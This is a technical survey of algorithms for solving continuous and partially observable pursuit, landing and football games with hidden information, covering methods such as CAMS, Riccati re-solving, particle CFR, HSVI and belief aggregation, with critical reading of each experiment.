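Hexner's game is a useful test because its exact solution is known. Ghimire and colleagues first compared CAMS with CFR+, MMD and a modified form of CFR on a version with one decision. The other methods used grids of 16, 36, 64 and 144 actions, and each program ran until player 1's strategy reached a set level of exploitability. All three grid methods needed more computation as the number of actions grew. CAMS doesn't use a grid, so the amount of computation it needed stayed the same.

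In the next test, on a game with four decisions, CAMS came much closer to player 1's true actions than Deep CFR, a neural-network version of CFR, did.

| | Deep CFR, smaller grid | Deep CFR, larger grid | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per decision | 9 | 16 | 2 at most, from a continuous range |
| Paths through the game | 43 million | 4.3 billion | 16 |
| CFR rounds | 1,000 | 100 | None |
| Sampled games per round | 10 | 5 | None |

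The test overstates how much of the difference is due to the learning algorithm. Deep CFR had only 9 or 16 actions to choose from, so even a perfect strategy on that grid could differ from the exact continuous one. It also had one twentieth as many sampled games on the larger grid, although that game has about a hundred times as many paths. The experiment does show that the limited choice of actions is hard to fix with a finer grid, because each refinement requires far more training.

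In the football paper, Ghimire and colleagues report strong improvements in accuracy and efficiency over earlier solvers for games with hidden information.

Randomness is much less useful in Hexner's game than in most of the board and dice games in Rudolph and colleagues' benchmark. In equilibrium, both types use a single shared action before the critical time, and each type uses its own single action afterwards. Random movements waste effort, and any difference between the two types' early movements reveals the target. The benchmark's ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the same methods would do in a game where success depends on keeping two types' movements identical for several steps and then separating them at the right moment.

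### Football with 22 players

The largest demonstration is a single football play with 11 players on each side and ten time steps. The attacking team intends one of two plays. The quarterback, who receives the ball at the start, will either run with it behind a push from teammates or throw it. The defenders know both possibilities and update their belief about which one is coming as the players move.

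Searching over a grid of actions would be impractical in the football game. If each player had ten possible accelerations in each of two directions, a team of 11 would have 100¹¹, or 10²², joint actions. Two teams acting ten times each would produce (10²²)²⁰ = 10⁴⁴⁰ paths. The game became practical to solve because, with two types, player 1, here the whole attacking team, needs at most two joint actions per step, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. The defenders' dual game has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths.

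In the solution, the attackers hide their intention until a critical moment, as in Hexner's game. Ghimire and colleagues point out that the two resulting plays resemble ones real teams use. The running play looks like an inside zone, where the blockers open a path near the middle of the field. The throwing play looks like a naked bootleg, where the quarterback suggests a run and then moves out to one side without blockers. The resemblance is encouraging because nobody programmed these plays into the solver, but it doesn't measure how exploitable the strategies are, and a game this large has no known exact solution to compare them with.

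The model is also much simpler than real football. Both teams see every player's position and movement perfectly, and the same actions always have the same result. A real defender may be looking the wrong way, and a real throw may miss. Each team also acts as a single player, so teammates never misunderstand each other.

A football team would usually have more than two possible plays. Ten plays would give the attackers 10¹⁰ paths over ten steps, and even with two plays, 40 steps would give about 10¹². The theorem keeps the computation from growing with the number of actions, but it still grows quickly with the length of the game. One way to handle longer games is to recompute the strategy during play. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, like Hexner's, *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) aims to make player 1's calculation fast enough for this.

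## Re-solving at every step in a drone landing game

The football solver computes its strategies before play begins. If wind then pushes a player off course, the best plan may change, but solving even Hexner's game again would take minutes. In *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, three of the four researchers who built that solver made the calculation fast enough to repeat at every step by restricting it to linear-quadratic games. In these games, the players' movements follow linear equations and their costs are quadratic.

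### The landing game

A drone has two possible landing zones, and an attacker doesn't know which one it will use. The drone wants to finish closer to its target zone than the attacker does. Both players see each other's positions, velocities and accelerations, so the drone's target is the only secret. The players' positions and velocities are two-dimensional, which makes eight numbers in total. Each player controls its own two-dimensional acceleration. The game lasts one unit of time, divided into ten steps.

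The drone's two types differ in how much they care about horizontal and vertical errors as well as in where they land.

| | Landing zone | Weight on horizontal error | Weight on vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | 20 |
| Type 2 | (1, 1) | 20 | 1 |

The final cost is the drone's weighted squared distance from its zone minus the attacker's. Both players are also penalized for accelerating, with a smaller penalty on horizontal acceleration for the attacker and on vertical acceleration for the drone.

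The weights give the drone a useful way to hide its goal. If the two types are equally likely and the drone never reveals its type, the best point to aim for has a horizontal position of (−1 × 1 + 1 × 20)/21, or about 0.90, and a vertical position of about −0.90. This point is far from both zones, but its vertical position is nearly right for type 1 and its horizontal position is nearly right for type 2, so both types can reduce their most heavily weighted error while moving identically.

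### Choosing how much to reveal

With two types, the drone needs at most two different actions at each decision, so the possible futures form a tree that splits in two at every step. The outer level of the solver chooses the probability that each type takes each branch, and these probabilities determine how much the attacker learns.

Suppose the types are equally likely, type 1 takes the first branch 80% of the time and type 2 takes it 30% of the time. The attacker sees which branch the drone takes and updates by Bayes' rule:

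- The drone takes the first branch with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.
- After the first branch, the probability of type 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.55, or about 0.73.
- After the second branch, it is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.45, or about 0.22.

The attacker would have learned nothing about the type if both types had used the same probabilities, and would have known it for certain if each type had always taken a different branch.

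After the first branch, the new belief also moves the best point for the drone to aim for, if it reveals nothing more, from (0.90, −0.90) to about (0.76, −0.96), which suits type 1 better. The next decision starts from this belief and has its own probabilities. A ten-step tree has 1,023 decision points, and each needs one probability per type, so the outer level has 2,046 probabilities to choose.

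### Solving the control problem backwards

Once these probabilities are fixed, the inner level finds the best accelerations by working backwards from the end of the game. The one-dimensional Hexner game, where player 1's effort costs 0.1 times the squared velocity, shows how this works. With steps of length 0.1, let W be the cost per unit of squared distance from the target after a step and W′ the cost before it. Choosing the best velocity for that step gives

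1/W′ = 1/W + 0.1/0.1.

W is 1 at the end, so it is 1/2 with one step left, 1/3 with two and 1/11 with ten. Player 2's effort cost is 0.4, so each step adds only 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 to 1/W, and ten steps give W = 1/3.5. These values match the players' total costs of 0.091 and 0.286 when player 1 revealed the target immediately. The calculation also shows that player 1's best move with n steps left is to cover 1/(n + 1) of the remaining distance.

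Engineers call this a Riccati recursion. In the drone game, the single numbers become matrices:

P′ = AᵀPA − AᵀPB H⁻¹ BᵀPA.

Here P describes the quadratic part of the cost after the step, and P′ describes it before the step. A describes how positions and velocities change without acceleration, B the effect of both players' accelerations, and H combines the cost of accelerating now with its effect on later costs. Similar formulas update the linear and constant parts of the cost. Where two branches meet, the solver averages their results, weighted by each branch's probability.

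One pass through the tree makes 2,046 of these updates, one for each branch. The pass gives the best acceleration for every possible position, including ones the players didn't expect to reach.

### Improving the branch probabilities

Each pass gives the expected cost of the whole game for the current probabilities. Every operation in the pass is smooth, so the program can also compute how a small change in each probability would affect the cost. It adjusts all the probabilities in the direction that lowers the cost, then runs the inner level again.

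In the one-dimensional Hexner game with 0.2 units of time left and both players at 0, if player 2 believes the target is at 1 with probability p, the cost when player 1 hides it is −⅓(2p − 1)². Suppose each of player 1's types has its own branch and takes it with probability α. Player 2's belief then becomes α or 1 − α, and the cost is −⅓(2α − 1)². The cost is about −0.013 at α = 0.6 and falls further as α increases. The program therefore keeps increasing α towards 1, where player 1 reveals the target completely and the cost is −0.333.

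At exactly α = 0.5, however, the slope is zero, so a program that started there would never move, even though no other value of α gives a higher cost. The researchers prove that the inner level has a unique solution for given branch probabilities if the time steps are short enough. In the drone game, steps of any length work, because each player's acceleration affects only that player's own movement. The outer level has no such guarantee, so it could settle on a poor way of revealing information.

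The researchers compared their solver's strategies with Hexner's exact solution in a two-dimensional version of the game, with targets at (0, −1) and (0, 1) and vertical acceleration penalized four times as heavily for player 2 as for player 1. The strategies matched, including the critical time of about 0.5 when player 1 stops hiding the target. The solver took less than a minute, compared with 5 minutes for the football solver on a MacBook with an M1 Pro chip. The researchers don't say what hardware the new solver used, so some of the difference may be due to a faster computer.

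Hexner's game is a fairly easy test of the outer level, because player 1 should reveal nothing before the critical time and everything afterwards. In the landing game, the best strategy depends on the players' positions and the attacker's belief, and there is no exact solution to check the results against.

### Re-solving under random disturbances

To test re-solving, the researchers added random noise to the attacker's velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each direction. If the noise is independent at every step and nobody corrects for it, the attacker's final position varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 in each direction. They compared a drone that kept its original strategy with one that re-solved the rest of the game at every step, starting from the current positions and belief.

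The original strategy can already respond to some of the noise, since the Riccati recursion gives an acceleration for every position. But the solver chose the branch probabilities for the starting position. Re-solving lets the drone change when and how much it reveals about its goal. If noise has carried the drone towards the wrong zone, for example, it may do better to keep its goal hidden for longer.

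Over 1,600 runs, re-solving lowered the drone's cost by an average of 0.1051, with a 95% interval from 0.0877 to 0.1232. The average improvement is clear, but it's hard to judge whether it is large enough to matter in practice because the researchers don't report the average total cost.

The effect on a single run is much less predictable. The standard deviation of the change was 0.3656, more than three times the average gain. The interval for the average is narrow only because most of this variation cancels out over 1,600 runs. If the changes follow a bell curve, re-solving would help in about 61% of runs and hurt in 39%, since a decision that is best on average can still turn out badly after an unfavorable disturbance. In about one run in six, re-solving would increase the cost by more than 0.26. An operator would need to average the results of about 33 landings to have a 95% chance of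 seeing any benefit.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of re-solving. The drone that re-solved also accounted for the expected cost of future noise, while the original strategy did not. Accounting for this cost can change the best branch probabilities, though not the best acceleration along a given branch. Some of the gain may therefore come from planning for noise, which a drone could also do before take-off.

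Each new solution took 71.5 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 59.6. If one unit of time is a second, the drone has 100 milliseconds per step. The average is within that limit, but the standard deviation is so large that some solutions must have exceeded it. The early steps are probably the slowest, because the remaining tree halves in size with each step. A simulation can pause until the solution is ready, but a real drone would need a fallback, such as continuing with its previous plan.

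Unlike the poker programs, the drone doesn't need a gadget to re-solve safely, because the attacker has no private information. The only belief is about the drone's type, and it depends on the drone's strategy, which the drone knows. So re-solving from that belief can't make the drone more exploitable, as long as each solution is exact. As in poker, the drone still has to plan for both types, not just its own.

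### When other things are hidden

The solver finds an equilibrium strategy only for the drone. It also computes the attacker's best replies, but the attacker would have to solve the dual game to find its own equilibrium strategy. The researchers leave this to future work because the linear-quadratic structure helps less in the dual game.

The drone's hidden information is also limited to its costs. In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Milzman and Maity (2026) study a game where one player's abilities are hidden instead. In their example, an evader is 1.5 times as effective along one of two axes, and the pursuer doesn't know which. Both types of evader can hide the difference by moving the same way, though this takes them different amounts of effort.

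Milzman and Maity don't allow randomized strategies, so the evader hides its type completely until a certain time and then fully reveals it. Their solver searches only for the revelation time and uses a Riccati equation for each phase. In a ten-unit game where the pursuer weakened and the evader grew stronger around time 5, the evader always did best by hiding its type for part of the game. The more sudden the change, the closer the best revelation time was to 5. The analysis assumes the evader chooses its plan before learning its type, and it may prefer a different plan once it knows.

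The problem becomes much harder when the players can't see the state. In *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, Guan, Shames and Summers (2026) consider linear-quadratic games where each player has only private, noisy measurements. They start with a player 2 that does nothing and compute each player's best response in turn. Player 1 first needs to estimate the state. Player 2 then needs to estimate the state and player 1's estimate, and in the next round player 1 needs to estimate the state and player 2's estimates. The state in the landing game has eight numbers, so these estimates would contain 8, 16 and 24 numbers and keep growing without limit.

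In simulated pursuits between spacecraft, Guan and colleagues found that the value of the game settled after a few rounds because the higher-order beliefs were hard to observe or influence. This suggests a planner could cut off the regress early in similar games. Their method is limited to linear strategies without randomization, so it can't compute the randomized signalling that the landing drone may need.

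In the landing experiment, the noise affected only the attacker, who could see the drone's acceleration exactly. Outside a simulation, wind would push both aircraft, and an attacker who saw the drone turn might not know whether it was heading for a landing zone or a gust had pushed it.

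## Continuous positions with finite moves in pursuit games

In the landing game, the drone and the attacker could see each other, and only the drone's target was secret. In many pursuits, the players don't know each other's exact positions either. Becker and Sunberg tested their planning method on a simple game of this kind, tag on an open plane. The pursuer and the evader start at random points in a square 0.5 units wide. At each step, each player moves in one of six directions and then learns only which quadrant the other player is in, such as north-east. The pursuer gains 1 for coming within 0.1 units of the evader, and the evader loses 1. The positions are continuous, but there are only a few possible actions and observations.

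### Why continuous positions trouble game trees

To solve a game tree, a program needs the expected reward at each point and the probability of each observation that may follow. In poker, it can work these out directly from the cards and bets. In tag, the same moves and quadrants could have come from infinitely many pairs of positions. Let h be the joint history, which contains everything both players have done and observed, and let a be their next pair of actions. The expected reward and the probability of the next observations o are

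r(h, a) = ∫ P(s | h) r(s, a) ds

p(o | h, a) = ∫ Z(o | a, s′) [∫ T(s′ | s, a) P(s | h) ds] ds′.

The first formula averages the reward over every state s the players could be in, and the second averages the observation over every state s′ they could reach.

Before anybody moves in tag, a standard formula for random points in a square gives a probability of about 0.105 that the players are within 0.1 units of each other. Each observation then rules out part of the four-dimensional space of possible positions, and each move shifts what remains, so after a few steps there is usually no convenient formula. An exact belief update has the same problem, because Bayes' rule requires an integral over all the previous positions.

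A grid would turn the integrals into sums, but it would have to be fine enough to show when the players are close. With cells 0.05 units wide, each player could be in any of 100 cells in the starting square, which gives 10,000 joint states for that square alone. If observations were continuous, the tree would also need a branch for every possible reading.

### A tree of particles

Becker and Sunberg represent the possible states with particles, which are weighted samples of those states. To extend the tree by one step, the program moves each particle at random according to the rules and multiplies its weight by the probability of the observation. The expected reward is then the weighted average of the particles' rewards. If the program estimated the starting probability of 0.105 from 100 particles, it would typically be off by about 0.03.

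Robots often track their surroundings with particles in this way. Becker and Sunberg give each joint history its own set of particles so that the particles don't depend on the players' unknown strategies. A joint history already contains the opponent's actions, so the strategy that produced them has no further effect on the state. The program can therefore build the tree before it knows either player's strategy.

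A joint history contains more than either player knows, so the program also groups the histories into information sets. In Becker and Sunberg's small example, player 1 has two actions and always makes the same observation, while player 2 has one action and makes one of two observations. This gives four joint histories after one step:

| Player 1's action | Player 2's observation | Player 1's information set | Player 2's information set |
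|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | C |
| 1 | 2 | A | D |
| 2 | 1 | B | C |
| 2 | 2 | B | D |

Each row has its own particles, but player 1 must use one strategy for both rows marked A, and player 2 must use one strategy for both rows marked C. If player 2 knew player 1's strategy, the belief at C would be a mixture of the particles from those two rows, weighted by how often player 1 chooses each action. As the strategies change during solving, these weights change but the particles stay the same.

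The program solves the tree with a sampled form of CFR. In each round, it tries every action for one player, draws the other player's actions from their current strategy and simulates the observations. An observation with a probability of 30% comes up about 30% of the time, so the program doesn't need to compute the second integral.

Sampling also greatly reduces computation. Each step of tag has 36 possible pairs of directions and four possible pairs of quadrant observations, because if the pursuer sees the evader to the north-east, the evader sees the pursuer to the south-west. Five steps therefore allow 144⁵, or about 62 billion, joint histories, while a sampled round explores at most 6⁵ = 7,776 paths for one player. This limit still grows quickly with the length of the game, to about 60 million for ten steps.

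### How much the guarantee covers

Becker and Sunberg prove a bound on the error that the particles introduce. For a fixed pair of deterministic strategies, the estimated payoff differs from the true one by at most

λ [2(1 − γᴰ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − 1]

with a probability of at least

1 − 5(4C)ᴰ⁺¹ exp(−Ck²).

Here C is the number of particles, D is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor. The analyst can choose λ, but k can't exceed λ/(4√2 V), where V is the largest total payoff. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, so in principle the method can handle a continuous space as well as a small grid.

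The bound gives no useful guarantee for the tag experiment, which used 100 particles and five steps. With these numbers, 5(4C)ᴰ⁺¹ is 5 × 400⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁶. The guaranteed probability is above zero only if k exceeds 0.61, which requires λ to exceed about 3.5V. The theorem then allows an error of at least 3.5V, but payoffs in the game differ by at most 2V. Without discounting, the formula would require at least 46 million particles to guarantee an error below a tenth of V with 95% probability.

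The corresponding bound for an equilibrium is even weaker, because the estimates must be accurate for all pairs of strategies at once. The proof adds up the probability of failure over all pairs, so the theorem requires finite sets of actions and observations to keep the number of pairs finite. Becker and Sunberg call their bounds "extremely loose" and present them as evidence that the approach is sound, not as a guide to how many particles to use.

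The evidence that the method works at practical sizes therefore comes from the experiment. Because both the tree and the solver involve chance, Becker and Sunberg solved the tag game 100 times, with 1,000 rounds of CFR each time. The resulting strategies were heavily randomized. The researchers plotted the average exploitability with a band of three standard errors and concluded that the method finds strategies with low exploitability.

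They estimated the best responses with POMCP, a search method for single-agent problems. This works because fixing one player's strategy leaves only one decision-maker. But POMCP may miss the best response, so the true exploitability could be higher than the estimate. The game also has less hidden information than it seems to, because each player can infer what the other observes and only their own moves are private.

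The program computes the whole five-step strategy before play. Becker and Sunberg say it can't yet replan online and suggest update-equivalence, the basis of Ataraxos's search, as one way to add this.

### A pursuer that sees through a neural network

*HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that does plan during play. It relies on one-sided information, where one player knows everything the other knows and more. In the paper's pursuit game, a neural network maps the pursuer's exact coordinates to one of nine cells. The pursuer learns only this cell, not its own exact position, and can't see the evader. The evader sees both positions exactly. The pursuer captures the evader when both are in the same cell.

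One-sided information largely removes the problem of beliefs about beliefs, because the evader knows the state. It is also a cautious assumption for the pursuer, since a strategy that works against a fully informed evader also works against one who knows less. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the model, also applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car uses a network that classifies a pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. Treating the pedestrian as a fully informed opponent gives a worst-case analysis of the car's decisions.

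The method handles continuous positions by using the structure of the neural network. Each unit in the network outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so the network divides the plane into a finite number of straight-edged regions and gives the same output throughout each one. The program can compute these regions and store one value for each. An ordinary grid would be less accurate because its cells wouldn't line up with the regions' irregular boundaries.

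The model also assumes that each pair of actions can lead to only finitely many new positions from any given point, which rules out continuous disturbances such as wind. Under this assumption, if the initial belief is a finite list of particles, every later belief is too, and the integrals become sums.

Sensor quality matters a great deal. Yan and colleagues trained a second, coarser network for the same game. With it, the pursuer often misjudged which cell it was in and moved the wrong way, and the evader exploited these errors.

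### Bounding the value before play

Before play, the program uses heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) to compute a lower and an upper bound on the game's value. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020) adapted this method from single-agent planning to one-sided games with finitely many states, and tested it on pursuit, patrolling and search games. Yan and colleagues later extended it to continuous positions.

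The lower bound is a list of functions, each giving a payoff for every state that the pursuer can guarantee from that state. To find the lower bound for a belief, the program averages each function over the particles and takes the highest result. The upper bound is a list of beliefs with a known maximum value for each. For other beliefs, the program interpolates between these values and adds an allowance for the distance to the listed beliefs.

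HSVI tightens the two bounds only where it matters for the start of the game:

1. At the initial belief, it solves the next step as a small game, once with the lower bound as the value of what follows and once with the upper bound.
2. It adds the results to the two lists.
3. It picks the pursuer action and observation that contribute most to the remaining gap, and moves to the belief they lead to.
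4. It repeats this until the gap is small enough for that depth, then returns to the start, updating the bounds again on the way.
5. It starts over until the gap at the initial belief is at most ε.

In the pursuit game, a capture is worth 100 and each step multiplies later rewards by 0.7, so the value lies between 0 and 100/(1 − 0.7), or about 333. Discounting limits how deep the search has to go, because even a difference of 333 in the value after 17 steps would change the value at the start by less than 1.

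Yan and colleagues proved that the method eventually reaches the chosen ε. In the 2024 experiment, they ran it for two hours, and it bounded the value between 5.07 and 6.07. For comparison, a guaranteed capture after eight steps would be worth about 5.8. The gap between the bounds is about a fifth of the lower one, which is fairly large for such a small game.

### One linear program per move

During play, each player solves one linear program per step, a standard optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. The pursuer keeps track of two things: a belief, and a promised payoff for each state in that belief, which comes from the stored lower bound. At each step, the linear program chooses the probability of each action and a mixture of stored functions to follow afterwards. It maximizes

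Σᵢ κᵢvᵢ,

where κᵢ is the weight of particle i and vᵢ is the payoff the pursuer can guarantee from that state, whatever the evader does next. It also requires every vᵢ to be at least as high as the payoff already promised for that state. After the pursuer acts and makes an observation, the chosen mixture provides the next set of promises.

These promised values serve the same purpose as the gadget in poker. DeepStack had to solve a subgame at every turn to obtain them, whereas here the program has stored them in advance.

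The biased pennies game shows how the promises work. Player 2 has covered a coin, and player 1 calls Heads with probability x. If player 1 believes both sides are equally likely, it expects to earn 1/2 by calling Heads and 1 by calling Tails, so an ordinary planner would always call Tails and earn nothing if the coin shows Heads. But if player 1 has promised 2/3 for each side, the linear program requires x ≥ 2/3 for Heads and 2(1 − x) ≥ 2/3 for Tails. Only x = 2/3 satisfies both, so player 1 plays the equilibrium strategy despite its wrong belief.

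Because the method tolerates inaccurate beliefs, the pursuer's program updates its belief as if the evader had moved completely at random, even though a clever evader would not. The belief therefore includes every position the evader could have reached. With the earlier method for finite states, the belief could lose the true state or even become empty. However, the list of possible positions may grow quickly, and the linear program grows in proportion to it. An evader with four moves per step, for example, could be in any of up to 65,536 positions after eight steps if no observation ruled any out. Yan and colleagues plan to look for less cautious assumptions about the evader's play.

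The evader uses the upper bound. It maintains an estimate of the pursuer's belief, updating it with the pursuer's actions and observations and the evader's own computed strategy. This estimate can be wrong because the pursuer assumes random moves. In one simulated position, the evader's estimate did not include a state that the pursuer considered possible.

Even so, Yan and colleagues proved that each player's strategy guarantees a payoff within ε of the game's value at the initial belief, against any opponent. With the bounds from the experiment, the pursuer earns at least 5.07 on average, and the evader can keep that average to at most 6.07. The evader's strategy doesn't fully exploit mistakes the pursuer makes during play.

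Yan and colleagues tested the method only on this small game. When they simulated the strategies, the pursuer tended to move towards the evader positions with the highest lower bounds. They do not report the time per move or matches against other programs, so the experiment shows that the method works but not how well it would scale.

### Grouping similar beliefs

The two hours of preparation are a practical problem because the bounds apply to only one set of rules and rewards. *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation* (Hammar and Alpcan, 2026) reduces the preparation for one-sided games with a finite number of states. Its method, SAB, chooses a limited set of representative beliefs and treats every other belief as the nearest one in the set. This gives a much smaller game in which both players can see the current representative belief.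 SAB estimates a value for each representative belief, then improves all the estimates in rounds, solving one linear program per belief in each round.

If the true value varies by at most ε within any group of beliefs, the error is at most ε/(1 − γ). The experiments used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so the bound is 100ε. A finer set of beliefs reduces the error, but the number of beliefs grows rapidly with the number of states. If all probabilities are multiples of 1/20, a game with two states needs 21 representative beliefs, one with five states needs 10,626, and one with 501 states needs about 6 × 10³⁵.

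Hammar and Alpcan compared SAB with HSVI on three kinds of small games. In the stopping game, an operator decides when to reset a computer network that an attacker may have entered. The other two are a pursuit game on a grid of at most 12 cells and a patrol game with at most four targets. The table gives the average time to reduce the error to 10.

| Game | SAB | HSVI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 6.9 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
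| Pursuit | 35.3 seconds | 153.9 seconds |
| Patrolling | 55.8 seconds | 321.9 seconds |

An error of 10 is still large. In the pursuit game, a capture earns 1 and searching the right cell succeeds half the time, so the value can't be above 50. With enough time, HSVI became slightly more accurate than SAB, so SAB is more useful for a quick approximation than for a precise solution.

SAB also handled a stopping game with 501 states and 10,000 possible observations, which was too large for HSVI. Hammar and Alpcan used only 100 representative beliefs, all limited to the two states in which the attacker had compromised either no computers or one, because most of the uncertainty in the game is between those states. SAB reached a low approximate exploitability sooner than neural fictitious self-play did, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards SAB because fictitious self-play didn't use this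 knowledge of the game. The error bound is also much less informative when the chosen beliefs cover so little of the belief space.

### When both players have private information

In most pursuits, neither side sees everything. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) extended HSVI to finite games in which both players have private information, but the computation required grows very quickly with the length of the game. Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues developed a faster alternative in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025).

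Escudie and colleagues start from the occupancy state, the joint distribution of the hidden state and both players' histories. Neither player can observe it, but each can consider all the occupancy states consistent with their own past strategy, whatever the opponent's was, and plan for the worst one. They proved that the resulting game has the same value and equilibria as the original.

Their program solves the new game with point-based value iteration, which computes values at sampled distributions and generalizes to nearby ones. With T steps and no discounting, their bound on exploitability becomes 2mT(T + 1)δ, where m is the largest reward or penalty in one step and δ is the largest distance from any reachable distribution to the nearest sample. In a four-step pursuit game with penalties up to 100, the bound is 4,000δ, so a useful guarantee requires very dense samples.

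In practice, the program did much better than the bound guarantees. The table shows exploitability in the pursuit games, where each player can see the other only from a neighbouring cell. Pruning means discarding samples and stored values that seem unnecessary, which saves time but weakens the guarantee.

| Board | Horizon | No pruning | Best pruned version | HSVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
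| 2 × 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 37 | 1 | Out of time | Out of memory |
| 3 × 3, version 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Out of time | Out of memory |
| 3 × 3, version 2 | 4 | 95 | 6 | Out of time | Out of memory |

These are tiny games compared with tag on an open plane. The largest has 81 states, four actions per player and six observations, and the time limit was two hours. Some of the other test games ran for ten steps, but measuring their exploitability took too much computation.

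Escudie and colleagues published a conservative policy iteration method in 2026 that made longer games feasible. It keeps one strategy per player and improves it only along the lines of play that the current strategies produce, rather than trying to cover all the distributions that might arise. Each update mixes a small amount of the improved strategy into the old one, and some random exploration keeps possible situations from dropping out of consideration.

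The new method solved two 100-step games in which both point-based value iteration and HSVI ran out of time. In a game where two senders compete for a radio channel, its exploitability was 0.03, compared with 0.2 for CFR+, and it took about a fifth of the time. In a contest between two cleaning robots, where the game's value is about 4.9, its exploitability was 0.68, compared with 2 for CFR+. Both games have only four states. Point-based value iteration, which covers more of the space, still did better in a ten-step version of the tiger game, with an exploitability of 0.18 compared with 0.24 for the new method.

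## Planning without prior training for camera drones and warehouse robots

The pursuit solvers in the previous section need a finite list of moves, and most work out their strategies before the game begins. At the 2025 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, Krusniak and colleagues presented a planner that handles continuous positions, observations and actions and needs no prior training. Their main test is a game of tag between two drones, each with a camera that points in the direction of flight. Each drone knows its own position but sees its opponent clearly only when the opponent is in front of it, so its flight path affects what it observes.

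### When a detour to look pays off

Suppose the pursuer is 1 unit east or west of the evader, with equal probability, and stays still. The evader can fly 2 units in total and wants to finish as far from the pursuer as possible. A planner that ignores future observations has to choose one path for both cases. Its best choice is to fly 2 units north, which leaves the evader √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 units, from the pursuer.

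The evader does better by flying 0.2 units east, looking, and then flying 1.8 units directly away from the pursuer. It finishes 2.6 units away if the pursuer is in the east and 3 units away if the pursuer is in the west, an average of 2.8.

The short flight east is active information gathering. It is worthwhile only because the rest of the plan depends on what the camera shows. A drone that gathers information passively still replans using whatever it sees, but it doesn't consider future sightings when choosing a path. Some earlier planners added a reward for useful observations to encourage robots to look around. Krusniak and colleagues add no such reward, so looking has value only if it improves the result of the game.

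### Why earlier planners fell short

Learned methods such as neural fictitious self-play can handle both hidden information and opponents, but they need long offline training, and some work only in discrete spaces. Online planners avoid this training, but Krusniak and colleagues describe existing ones as "either partially observable or multiplayer; never both". Their own method combines the two kinds.

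Belief-space planning deals with hidden information for a single robot. The robot plans with a probability distribution over its possible positions, so it may take a longer route past a landmark to get a better position estimate for later. Model predictive game play extends model predictive control to settings with opponents. After every step, the robot computes new plans for all the players together, looking for an equilibrium. *ALGAMES* (2019) introduced a fast solver for this, which looks for Nash equilibria because the main alternative, in which one robot commits to a plan and the others respond, can make the leader too aggressive. Standard model predictive game play assumes that every player can see the complete state.

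Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space*, had already combined game theory with belief-space planning, representing beliefs as bell curves. In simulation, their planner won 44% more races than a version without game theory and 34% more than one without belief-space planning. To keep the computation manageable, they assumed that each robot's belief about another robot matches that robot's belief about itself. This rules out some important situations, such as when a drone behind a wall knows where it is but its pursuer doesn't.

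Researchers still use similar shortcuts. In *Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation* (Qiu, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026), robots that can't communicate each assume that the others' estimates of the situation match their own. The method reduced the robots' average cost by up to 40% compared with equilibrium policies that ignored noise. However, it computes its policies before the robots set out.

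Interactive POMDPs can represent the drone behind the wall using several levels of belief, but they need a great deal of computation. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, approximated the nested beliefs with particles. Each particle contains a model of the other player, which has its own set of particles, and so on. With 100 particles per set, three levels require 100³, or a million, particles. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) makes a similar hierarchy easier to compute by valuing actions as if the state were visible, so it gives no value to actions that only gather information.

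### One distribution for all the players

Krusniak and colleagues avoid the belief hierarchy by computing all the players' policies together. A policy takes a player's latest observations and returns an action. The planner also tracks a joint distribution q(x, z) over the true state x and all the players' recent observations z. This distribution is similar to the occupancy state that Escudie and colleagues used, but with continuous states and a limited memory.

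The joint distribution is enough to choose an action after any observation. If player i has observed zᵢ, the probability of the remaining hidden information is q(x, z)/p(zᵢ), where p(zᵢ) is the overall probability of that observation. Dividing by p(zᵢ) scales the expected cost of every action by the same factor, so it doesn't change which action is best.

For example, suppose the evader has a 30% chance of seeing the pursuer on its left, and that its cost would then be 2 if it fled right and 5 if it fled left. In the joint distribution, these options contribute 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to the total cost, so fleeing right is still better. Minimizing the total cost over all observations therefore also gives the planner the best action for each one. This assumes that the policy can choose its action for each observation independently, but a small neural network may have to compromise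 between observations.

In the main experiments, the planner keeps 1,000 particles and looks six steps ahead. Each particle contains a possible state for all the players, together with the observations each of them might recently have made. One decision works like this:

1. The planner draws ten particles at random and simulates the next six steps from each, using the current policies for all the players.
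2. It calculates how small changes to each player's policy would affect that player's cost, and adjusts each policy to lower it.
3. It repeats steps 1 and 2 about 100 times.
4. It gives the player's own policy the real observations and carries out only the first action.
5. It moves all 1,000 particles forward one step using the computed policies, and generates new observations for each player.

The planner's policies are small neural networks, which it trains entirely during the game. It starts each decision with the networks from the previous one.

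Because step 2 follows gradients, the costs, movements and observations must all change smoothly. A real camera detects nothing outside its field of view, so a small turn would usually make no difference to a drone facing away from its opponent. The simulated camera therefore always returns a position, but the reading becomes noisier as the opponent gets further outside the field of view. Turning slightly towards the opponent then makes the reading slightly less noisy, so following the gradient can turn the drone to face the opponent.

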